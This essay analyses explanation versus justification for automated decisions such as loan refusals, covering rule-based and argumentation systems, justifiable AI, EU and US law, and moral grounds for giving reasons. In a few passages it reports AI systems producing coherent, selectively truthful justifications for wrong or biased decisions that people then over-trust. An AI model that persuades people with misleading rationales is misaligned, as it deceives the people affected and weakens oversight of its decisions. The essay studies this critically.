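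Each defence would leave Tom with a question. Suppose he swapped places with the patient ranked 90th, who is also Black and just as young and healthy. The distribution between the groups would be the same, so a defence of the distribution can't explain why Tom is 57th and not 90th. Only the procedure can explain that. But a fair procedure may still be the wrong one to use. Tom could accept that the draw was honest and still object that hospitals shouldn't allocate kidneys by lottery.

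The distribution can also be evidence about the procedure. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which fifty of the hundred places go to white patients, and a fair lottery makes them all equally likely. The chance that it would put all the white patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹. Anyone who saw this queue should doubt that the lottery was fair, even if the hospital believed it was.

A good distribution doesn't prove that the procedure was acceptable either. Babic and colleagues then suppose that the hospital in their flu example notices the racial imbalance and switches from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest, most of whom are Black. The final group of treated patients is racially balanced, but a poor patient turned away before the switch could complain that the hospital would have treated them afterwards. Babic and colleagues think the hospital should at least disclose the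 switch and the reason for it, which may itself need a justification.

### Who has to justify what to whom

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, think that institutions should decide who is owed a justification before choosing what to explain. They start from the idea that an institution is accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a penalty when the justification is inadequate. A king who treats his subjects well because he fears rebellion isn't accountable to them, since he doesn't owe them reasons.

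Gillis and Simons imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and asks why it happened. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel and the molecules in the side of the car. The driver wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier, and wants Ford to answer. Gillis and Simons compare this report to a technical explanation of a model. They also imagine a Facebook tool that shows users how their News Feed would change if they were female or lived in California. The tool might be accurate, but it wouldn't justify Facebook's choice to rank posts by engagement, and it might distract people from asking about that choice.

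Gillis and Simons conclude that institutions should justify their design choices mainly to regulators. An individual rarely has the expertise to assess a model and can't detect a pattern of discrimination from a single decision. Regulators can examine thousands of decisions and impose penalties. Regulators should ask about the system's goals, the outcome it predicts, the training data, the features, and how staff use their discretion. The institution should give reasons for each answer.

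This is a good way to find problems like the racial bias in the American health-care algorithm, which showed up only when researchers compared many patients. But regulators make mistakes too, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did over Robodebt. And a regulator who approves the lender's cut-off will never learn that one applicant's defaults came from an illness.

Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the use of a model on a whole population, and make developers and institutions responsible for showing that the model is reliable. When someone contests a single decision, that person has to find the error. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is a vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much of it. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has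 to argue that his case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. Huang and Grote think that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review, so he doesn't have to prove this at once.

This division seems sensible when the affected person has the missing information, as Yaojun does. It is much less fair when the institution has it. An applicant can't object to another customer's defaults without knowing that they are on file. Huang and Grote suggest that a bank check its records with the applicant, which would catch the error without explaining the model.

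Their narrow use of "justification" is also open to dispute. They acknowledge that Dishaw (2025) takes the opposite view, that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. The thousand refusals partly support both views. The lender's defence of its cut-off applies to all 1,000 people, but it isn't a sufficient reason to refuse the 125 who could have proved that a past illness had caused their defaults.

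## Methods that generate justifications

A lender that refuses 1,000 people can justify its cut-off once for all of them, but it is unlikely to have enough staff to write a justification for each person. Researchers have been trying since the 1970s to build software that writes individual justifications. Every such method needs a norm to judge decisions by. Some methods take the norm from experts, some from a written policy or earlier decisions, and some get it from a language model.

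### Expert systems

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It applied several hundred if-then rules that medical experts had helped to write. When MYCIN requested a fact about the patient, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "HOW" showed the rules it had used to reach a conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to be more willing to accept a program that could explain its actions.

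MYCIN's answers were accurate causal explanations, but they turned out to be poor teaching material. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omitted the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. A student needs to know this to work out when to break the rule, for example if no other drug would save the child's life.

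In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), Clancey examined MYCIN's rules while trying to build a tutoring program from them. The rules had different kinds of justification. Many linked symptoms to diseases, and people could justify those links only by using a deeper model of the disease, which MYCIN didn't contain. Even the order of the conditions in a rule could reflect a medical strategy that nobody had recorded.

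William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, was an attempt to keep the reasons. Developers gave XPLAIN medical facts and general principles of treatment, and it derived a working program from them and stored the derivation. Swartout used it to rebuild part of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. One of the facts was that high calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm in the same dangerous way. One of the principles was to give less of a drug to a patient whose condition adds to the drug's dangers. XPLAIN combined them into an instruction to check the patient's calcium and lower the dose if it was high. A doctor who asked why the program needed the calcium level would get the medical reason as well as the rule.

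The principle about dangerous drugs is a norm, so XPLAIN could produce a real justification for a dose, but not for the principles themselves, which it took as given. The method also works only for programs derived from stated principles. A lender's neural network learns from past repayments, so there is no derivation to store.

In 1992, Michael Wick and William Thompson observed that experts who explain a conclusion usually build a tidy case for it afterwards and leave out their false starts. Their program, Rex, explained the conclusions of a separate system. It used its own store of knowledge to build a new argument from the data to the conclusion, a method they called reconstructive explanation. They tried it on a system that diagnosed problems with concrete dams. Something similar could work for a neural network, because the argument doesn't have to follow the original reasoning. This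 also means that the method can produce a good argument for an answer that the system reached through a fault. Even if that answer is justifiable, the fault will still be in the system when it handles the next case.

In the 1970s, the researchers thought of a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule was correct. Clancey (1993) takes a more modest view in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, calling such records "post-hoc design rationales". They help people understand why someone wrote a rule, and improve it, but they don't prove that it is correct.

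### Algocate and written norms

Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer designed Algocate, a 2021 prototype for people who want to contest a decision. They argue that anyone who claims a decision is good must cite an independent definition of a good decision and give evidence that it applies to the case. The definition, which they call a norm, can be an explicit rule, an objective, or a set of reference decisions that people accept as sound. They applied the prototype to credit decisions.

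The 900-euro applicant could use a system of this kind as follows. (The figures are invented, and the norm is a set of 5,000 past decisions that a review committee has approved.)

1. The challenge. The applicant claims that the lender should have approved the loan because they have a stable job.
2. The norm. The program compares this claim with the 5,000 reference decisions.
3. The evidence. The committee approved 70% of reference applicants with stable jobs, which supports the applicant. But only 30 of the 200 who also had two recent defaults got a loan, or 15%.
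4. The reply. The lender states that a stable job usually leads to approval, but not for people with two recent defaults, and gives the figures.

The applicant can then make a narrower challenge, for example that they have paid every debt since the defaults. Suppose 40 of the 200 had done the same, and the committee approved 26 of them (65%). The norm now favours the applicant, so the lender should reconsider. The lender's reply in step 4 was true, but the lender had compared the applicant with the wrong group. Letting applicants propose their own comparisons is therefore an important safeguard, though it requires them to know what the data contain.

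If the reference files don't record illness, no challenge about illness can succeed. And if the committee was prejudiced, the program will justify prejudiced decisions. An explicit rule is easier to check, because the only question is whether the applicant's file meets it, but the applicant may object to the rule itself.

Some proposals rely on documents instead of software. *"Just" Algorithms* (2021) proposes that organisations prepare a justification statement showing in practical terms why their system isn't unfair or discriminatory, perhaps drawing on an assessment of its impact. Such a statement could defend using a model on everyone, but the lender would still have to justify its decision to the applicant who had paid every debt since the defaults.

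### Arguments and precedents

Researchers in AI and law have long studied how one argument defeats another, and some now apply this work to decisions by opaque models. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue between an institution and the person affected. In the paper's example, a lender first asserts, without giving a reason, that it should reject a loan. The applicant asserts the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The lender answers that people over 18 can't have a youth loan, and the applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 can. If the lender's policy contains that exception, the applicant is winning until the lender points to an identity card that gives the applicant's age as 26.

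Bare assertions are the weakest arguments in this scheme, and arguments from the system's input data, such as the card, are the strongest. The policy and the context determine how the other arguments rank. The side that can't produce a strong enough reply loses. Even the card can be challenged, because the system may have misread it.

The refused applicant's dispute shows how a computer could work out which argument wins. Suppose the lender's policy is to disregard defaults caused by a documented illness. In a standard formal approach that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it is defeated by an argument that stands.

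| Argument | What it attacks | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The lender should refuse, because two recent defaults put the score above 0.6 | Nothing | No |
| B. Illness caused the defaults, so the policy disregards them | A | Yes |
| C. The file contains no medical evidence | B | No |
| D. A hospital letter covers the months of the missed payments | C | Yes |

Nothing attacks D, so it stands and defeats C. C was the only attack on B, so B stands too and defeats A. The lender then has to rescore the application without the defaults, which gives about 0.45, and approve it. If the applicant had no letter, C would stand, B would fall and the refusal would stand.

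The result depends on whether the lender has an exception for illness. If it had none, the applicant would have to argue that the policy was unfair. Dignum and colleagues allow arguments based on values, such as "The decision is not fair", as well as arguments about factual errors or about similar people who got a different answer. But two parties who disagree about fairness may not agree on a standard for deciding which argument is stronger. Dignum and colleagues also say that automatic arbitration would require the institution to fix a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and they accept that people might contest the list too.

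Precedent-based methods use earlier cases as the standard for justifying a decision. Legal researchers have developed them since the 1980s, when Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secret disputes by comparing them with past cases. A common formal rule is that a past case settles a new one if the new case is at least as strong, meaning that it has every factor that supported the earlier result and no additional factors against that result.

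Suppose the lender once approved a borrower with two defaults who had a stable job and had since paid every debt. The refused applicant matches this borrower on all three points but has a low income, so the lender can distinguish the two cases. Now suppose the applicant finds that the lender approved another borrower with two defaults, a low income and a stable job, who had not paid every debt since. The applicant is at least as strong as this borrower on every point, so the lender has to approve the loan, call the earlier approval a mistake, or name a relevant factor that both sides have left out.

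In 2021, Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma used a model's training data as precedents for arguing about its outputs, and tested the idea on three data sets. The main difficulties were choosing among many possible explanations and keeping them short. Loans pose another difficulty, because the training data record whether borrowers repaid. A past borrower's default is evidence about risk, but it isn't a precedent for refusing anyone, since the lender approved that loan. A lender that wanted to argue from precedent would need a record of its decisions and some reason to think they were good.

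### Systems that argue for their own answers

Language models can generate a defence without anyone first writing down a norm. The philosophers who devised Chemo describe an imaginary system of this kind, which they call Justifiable AI. As in Bank Loan, one model makes a recommendation and a second defends it. The second model is trained on the relevant subject, including moral philosophy, and its argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. It supplies normative reasons directly, whereas Baum and colleagues wanted a system to supply something like its own motivating reasons.

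The philosophers argue that when an 80% reliable system gives a decisive reason for its answer, we should follow it over a 99% reliable system that gives no reasons. This is their reply to the possible objection that only the first model's reliability matters.

This is correct if the reason really is decisive, but the user has to be very good at recognising one. Assume that the two systems answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 206 times:

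The silent system is right: 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.20 = 198

The arguing system is right: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 8

Suppose the user is convinced by 90% of the arguments for right answers and 30% of those for wrong answers. The user will be convinced correctly about 7 times and wrongly about 59 times. Following the arguments would improve the user's results only if the user were convinced by fewer than about 4% of those for wrong answers.

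The philosophers accept that people can fall for bad arguments, but reply that whether an argument justifies a decision is a separate question from whether people can tell. They add that a system can be both reliable and able to argue, and that people are better at finding mistakes in others' reasoning than at reasoning soundly from scratch. They also think people will tend to detect bad recommendations, because any argument for an unjustifiable decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning. In a footnote, they count failing to draw a relevant inference as a mistake. This weakens the safeguard, because a doctor or banker who can check a false statement may still never notice an omission.

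Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, advocates justifiable AI for credit scoring, with legal, procedural and social norms as the standard. He writes that the few publications to use the term so far connect it with chatbots that retrieve legal rationales or supporting evidence. Retrieval is a more modest task than composing a moral argument, and its results are easier to check because a reader can look up the source.

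Another approach is to keep the language model from making the decision. A model given a patient's records and the entry criteria for a clinical trial can output that the patient is ineligible without showing how that follows from the criteria. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that leaves the decision to solvers, which are programs that work out what follows from a set of formal conditions. The solvers return the decision with its derivation, the assumptions it depends on and the conditions that would reverse it. For example, a trial might exclude anyone who has had a recent heart attack, and the decision might assume that "recent" means within six months. A doctor who knew that the trial's organisers meant three months could change the assumption and run the system again.

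The norm here is the trial's own criteria. If somebody mistranslates a criterion into formal conditions, the solver will produce a valid derivation of the wrong decision. The method also can't show that the criteria are good. A lender could use the method for written conditions, such as a minimum age, but the lender has no written conditions from which a solver could derive a score of 0.8.

### The case against automating justification

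Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications, at least at present, because values don't follow from facts. They think training a model on people's moral opinions doesn't solve this problem. They criticise the Moral Machine project, in which participants chose whom a self-driving car should save and researchers drew moral conclusions from the most common preferences. We have no "moral microscope", they say, so an automated system would probably treat the majority view as right. They would use public opinion only within what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

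This is a good objection to the second model in Justifiable AI, which would have to choose among competing principles or learn them in training. It is much weaker against Algocate or VERDICT, where people choose the norm and the software checks whether it applies. A language model could also set out the arguments for several principles and leave the choice to a committee.

Some of the benefits that Babic and colleagues expect from justifications would be harder to automate. Having to give reasons can check a decision-maker's power, because it puts a claim on record that others can challenge. It can also prompt the decision-maker to stop and think, and show respect for the person who has lost out. A refusal letter written by software still puts a claim on record, but it doesn't make anyone at the lender stop and think if no one there reads it. Babic and colleagues also warn that justifications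 can become an opiate for placating people, and software would make such letters very easy to produce.

### Justifying almost any decision

*How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) tested how easily a dishonest institution could defend itself with true statements. Zhou and Joachims used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, whom officials had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. After removing unsuitable records, they had data on 6,172 people. They used 4,937 of these people's records as public reference data and the other 1,235 as new cases.

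They then simulated four ways of classifying the new cases as high-risk or low-risk: using the original COMPAS predictions, ranking people by race alone, correctly identifying everyone who reoffended within two years, and choosing at random. A separate program tried to justify every classification from all four.

Each justification was a claim that people who shared certain facts with the defendant were significantly more, or less, likely to reoffend than arrested people in general. It could cite up to three facts, such as the number of earlier convictions or the type of charge, but never race, age or sex. The program searched every combination and kept those that passed a test of statistical significance on the reference data. It didn't correct for the number of tests, so some would have passed by chance. Even without these chance results, the program could find support for opposite conclusions,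 because everyone belongs to many groups at once. For example, a person with a serious charge and no juvenile record may belong to one group with a high rate of reoffending and another with a low rate.

For 850 of the 1,235 people, or 69%, the program could justify either classification. Overall, it could defend 88% of the classifications made by race alone and 92% of those made by a system that was always right. A defendant could confirm the stated claim in the public records, but couldn't tell whether the system had used it or had treated similar people the same way. A verifiable justification would give the defendant almost no evidence about whether the system was racist.

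Zhou and Joachims then supposed that an auditor could see all the cases, decisions and justifications together. One of their measures, sufficiency, is the share of people fitting a justification who got the same classification. For example, a program might justify a high-risk label by citing three earlier convictions. If 60 of the 100 people with three earlier convictions got that label, the sufficiency would be 0.6. The table gives each system's average sufficiency when the program gave no justification for any classification it couldn't defend.

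| How the system classified people | Share it could justify | Sufficiency | Sufficiency if justifications may cite race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS predictions | 92% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| By race alone | 88% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Always right | 92% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| At random | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Comparing the justifications exposed many conflicts but didn't clearly identify the racist system. Even the system that was always right scored only 0.67, because short justifications leave out most of what distinguishes one person from another. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold separating dishonest justifications from honest but simplified ones.

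The last column reveals much more. When the researchers let justifications cite race, the racist system's score rose from 0.62 to 0.92, while the other scores hardly changed. An auditor could make this comparison without official justifications, by testing their own guesses against the cases and decisions. Zhou and Joachims conclude that opening decisions to outside auditors may do more to expose an unfair system than a right to an explanation would. However, the racist system in their simulation was extreme, and a smaller bias would probably be harder to see.

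The experiment also gives reason to doubt that bad recommendations will be easy to recognize. The program defended race-based classifications without stating anything false about the reference data. It left out the facts that counted against them, much as the letters in Bank Loan left out the lower cut-off for white applicants. Algocate would at least let the person affected bring up a different group.

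### What happens when people read justifications

Zhou and Joachims assumed that a simple, relevant and verifiable justification would satisfy its recipient, but didn't test this on anyone. Kolářová and Schmude claim that justifications influence whether people intend to accept or contest a decision, but theirs is a position paper. The relevant experiments mostly concern advice or factual claims rather than decisions about the participants.

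Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict with an argument for it, while others used search results. Those who read the arguments were faster and about as accurate. But when the model's argument was wrong, they relied on it too much and had more trouble spotting the bad answer. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this problem, though it didn't make them significantly more accurate than people with search results.

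Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) also measured accuracy, on three tasks in which participants worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct, and the teams did no better than with recommendations alone.

In an older experiment, published in 1995, Richard Ye and Paul Johnson directly compared justifications with descriptions by having 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The auditors could see a trace of the rules behind a conclusion, a justification that gave the rationale for a step in the reasoning, or an account of the system's overall strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes to the system most. Scott and colleagues had hoped MYCIN's explanations would have this effect, but Ye and Johnson measured how far the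 auditors came to accept the conclusions, not whether they could catch a wrong one.

Tajouri and colleagues define a justification partly by whether the affected person can find it reasonable, so by their definition greater acceptance would count as some success. If a justification must instead show that a decision is warranted, acceptance is a good result only when the decision is sound. A better test for lenders would include both sound and unsound refusals, give some people a description and others a justification, and count how many unsound refusals each group caught. A third group could read the best case for approving the loan and the best case for refusing it.

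## What the law requires decision-makers to state

The main laws on automated lending require lenders to explain how they reached a decision, but seldom require them to tell the applicant why it was right. Public bodies usually have to say more about their decisions than lenders do.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let a loan applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

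Neither article mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, does. Górski notes that scholars have disagreed about whether the GDPR grants a full right to explanation or only a limited right to information.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recognised a right to explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Despite the poor rating, the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

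An Austrian court ruled that CK needed more information, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the company had already done enough. CK went to a second court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that CK needed her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said that the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

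The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using CK's data to reach the result, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, and had to show her which of her data the company had used. The company had to provide it even if the calculation was complex. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used the data.

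The Court considered it insufficient to provide a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company had used a different profile from the one it disclosed, CK was entitled to the profile it actually used and to an explanation of the difference. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

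For the 900-euro applicant, a letter like this would probably be enough:

> We used your income, employment status and credit history to estimate your risk of default. The estimate was 0.8, and we refuse applications above 0.6. Without your recent defaults, the estimate would have been about 0.45 and we would have approved the loan.

This is a causal explanation. The word "actually" in the Court's test rules out a justification that the lender invents afterwards, but the letter doesn't have to include a justification at all. A lender whose model penalised surnames beginning with K could meet the test by admitting that a different surname would have led to approval.

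Some of the judgment's language suggests that companies must justify their decisions, but it doesn't clearly require this. The Court says that people need to understand the reasons that led to a decision before they can contest it, but those reasons may be bad ones. It also cites official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on", and the word "or" seems to allow a lender to give only its criteria.

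The GDPR requires companies to process personal data lawfully and fairly, and to be able to show that they do. A lender must therefore be able to justify its use of the data, but it may have to give that justification only to a regulator or court, much as Gillis and Simons recommend.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states then dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU was discussing a second compromise text in April 2026. That summer, the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation.

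### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to explanation that applies from 2 August 2026. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

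The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role means explaining how it affected the decision. The "main elements" are more ambiguous. They plausibly include both the score and the lender's cut-off, and perhaps the lender's reasons for refusing, but the article doesn't require the lender to show that those reasons were good.

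The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Article 86's wording or start date, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to those systems, until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but didn't.

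Another amended provision may matter more, because it applies the Act to organisations using high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this also exempts a lender with an older system from Article 86. Organisations using systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

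Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. Member states had to apply that directive from 20 November 2026. But the exception applies only "to the extent" that the rights overlap, so Article 86 could still cover loans outside the directive.

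### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. It therefore couldn't give "you scored 0.8 and our limit is 0.6" as its only reason, even if that were true.

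The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. But it must disclose the real factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with creditworthiness.

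The commentary also lets lenders choose the principal reasons in different ways, such as comparing the applicant with everyone who applied or with people who only just qualified. Suppose most people who only just qualify also have low incomes, but no defaults. The first comparison would give both income and defaults as reasons for refusing the 900-euro applicant, while the second would give only the defaults. Both answers are accurate, but they explain the refusal relative to different groups.

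In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use a model too complex for them to understand. In 2023, it added that they can't tick the nearest reason on the official sample form if it isn't the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". These circulars only interpreted existing law, so the duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on them.

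A notice to the 900-euro applicant could read:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. Our principal reasons were:
>
> - recent defaults on credit obligations
> - level of monthly income
>
> [The lender's name and address, the standard paragraph on credit discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that enforces it with this lender.]

If the defaults came from a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require further details, including how to get a copy of the report and dispute it. The sample form includes the phrase "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but that would be inaccurate here unless the model compared income with the size of the loan.

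The notice is useful to someone who has never defaulted, because they can see from it that the file is probably wrong. But the lender doesn't have to use the notice to defend predicting repayment from defaults, setting the cut-off at 0.6, or ignoring the illness that caused the missed payments. It may have to defend some of these choices if someone sues it for discrimination.

### Public bodies

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but statutes often require them to, and courts do too where it would be unfair not to. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give prisoners serving mandatory life sentences reasons for departing from the judges' advice on their minimum terms.

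The House of Lords set out what makes reasons adequate in *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004). A planning inspector had let a Gypsy woman in chronic ill health keep her home on protected green-belt land because she had nowhere else to go. The Lords upheld the permission. They held that reasons can be brief but must let the reader understand why the official decided as they did and what they concluded on the main disputed issues.

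A public lender under this duty couldn't send the American notice to an applicant who had argued that illness caused the defaults. It would have to respond to that argument, either by rejecting the evidence of illness or by explaining why the defaults still counted. The American credit rules don't require a private lender to respond to anything the applicant has said.

The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. The decision-maker must then state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. An agency using Robodebt's method would have had to state that its evidence was an average. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court required agencies making policy decisions to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

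Public bodies therefore often have to both explain how they reached a decision and justify it. They have to connect the facts to a legal standard or purpose, and under *Chenery* and *Vavilov* they can't rely on grounds they thought of later. A court usually asks whether the reasons are lawful and adequate, and can accept reasons for a decision it wouldn't have made itself.

### What reason-giving is for

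*The Case Against Explainability* identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law and examines whether tools that explain AI outputs to the people affected can serve those purposes. The argument is conceptual and draws on earlier research.

| Purpose | How reasons serve it | Whether explanation tools can do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Better and fairer decisions | People who must give reasons take more care | No, because a model feels no such pressure |
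| Due process | Reasons help people prepare an appeal and give courts a record | No, because the tools give experts clues that laypeople can't use, and companies can manipulate them |
| Respect for human agency | Reasons treat people as autonomous | Not for the decision-maker, which is now a machine, and doubtful for the person affected |
| The decision-maker's authority | Reasons make decisions easier to accept | Yes, perhaps better than human decision-makers can |

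The last result is worrying because people may accept decisions they should challenge. The paper cites research in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong answers, and a finding that people were more willing to comply with a computer's request that came with an empty justification. It concludes that a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good.

The paper is probably too pessimistic about the first two purposes. It assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker, but the lender still chooses the model and has to sign the notice. A lender that would have to print "first letter of surname" as a reason might well remove that factor. A short notice like the American one can also help someone appeal, even though it looks nothing like the charts data scientists use.

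### A right to legal justification

Górski argues that a right to explanation in credit scoring should include a legal justification, because "explanation" in AI is a technical term that reflects developers' needs, while consumers need information they can act on to protect their interests. Neither the raw output of explanation tools nor a bare statement that the lender used AI gives them that. Górski concludes that a lender should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision.

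Górski compares the lender to a Polish judge who consults an expert. The judge may nearly always agree with the expert, but can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank that refuses a loan based on a score it bought from a credit agency should have to give more explanation than that the score was too low.

The best textual support for a duty to justify decisions comes from the official guidelines that the Court of Justice also cited. They recommend telling people why the categories of data are considered relevant and why a profile is relevant to the decision. A lender following them would have to give some justification, but only a limited one. It could say that past defaults predict repayment problems, without defending its cut-off or its treatment of illness.

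The rest of the argument is weaker. Raw attribution figures may well be useless to consumers, but lenders could give a plain causal explanation instead. "With no recent defaults, we would have approved you" gives the applicant something to act on without justifying the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate financial information. An applicant who learned that their surname had counted against them could cite that rule even if the lender gave no legal argument.

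The directive's wording doesn't help much either. It requires an explanation of the assessment, including the "logic" and risks of the automated processing and its "significance" and "effects" on the decision. Górski thinks "significance" and "effects" call for more than a technical description. They do, but they still raise causal questions about how much the score mattered and what it led to.

Górski also treats the GDPR as a guide to the directive because the wording is similar. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is therefore a problem for the broad reading, because the Court described a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result, and suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, obliges the EU's own administration "to give reasons for its decisions". Neither the GDPR nor the directive puts that obligation on a private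 lender.

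## Which moral grounds call for explanation and which for justification

A lender that has met its legal duties may still have a moral duty to tell a refused applicant more. Philosophers have defended such a duty on several grounds, including people's need to plan their lives and to get mistakes corrected. The philosophers who devised Chemo argue that any reason to want a transparent system, including these, is really a reason to want a justifiable one.

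These philosophers use "transparency" to mean the openness of an algorithm's inner workings. Causal explanation covers more, including the facts in the applicant's file, the lender's cut-off and what the staff did with the score. The philosophers also accept that checking a system for unfairness may require access to its training data and to records of how developers tested it. So even if applicants have no use for a network's weights, it doesn't follow that a justification can replace a causal explanation.

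### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, to improve its schools. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain. *The Right to Explanation* compares such cases with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and never tell him the charge.

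Vredenburgh argues that people in this position can't engage in informed self-advocacy, which means representing their interests to decision-makers and pursuing those interests within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks it matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them. People have a *right* to explanation there only if they need it to protect this interest and nobody could reasonably object to the burden it imposes.

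Having a say requires what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. In late 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people wouldn't have understood the question or known which considerations mattered. People who know the agency's reasons can at least ask how those reasons relate to their own interests.

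Accountability also requires reasons. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs and got none of them, though he was qualified. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed an official complaint. Vredenburgh points out that someone with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family probably wouldn't have filed one. If the employer had been required to say why it considered the test relevant, such a person would have had something to dispute.

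A normative explanation of this kind is less than a full justification. A lender can give such an explanation by saying that it counts defaults because they predict missed payments. It need not show that this reason outweighs the objections to the rule. The applicant, or somebody helping them, can then raise those objections.

#### Causes of repayment and motives for refusal

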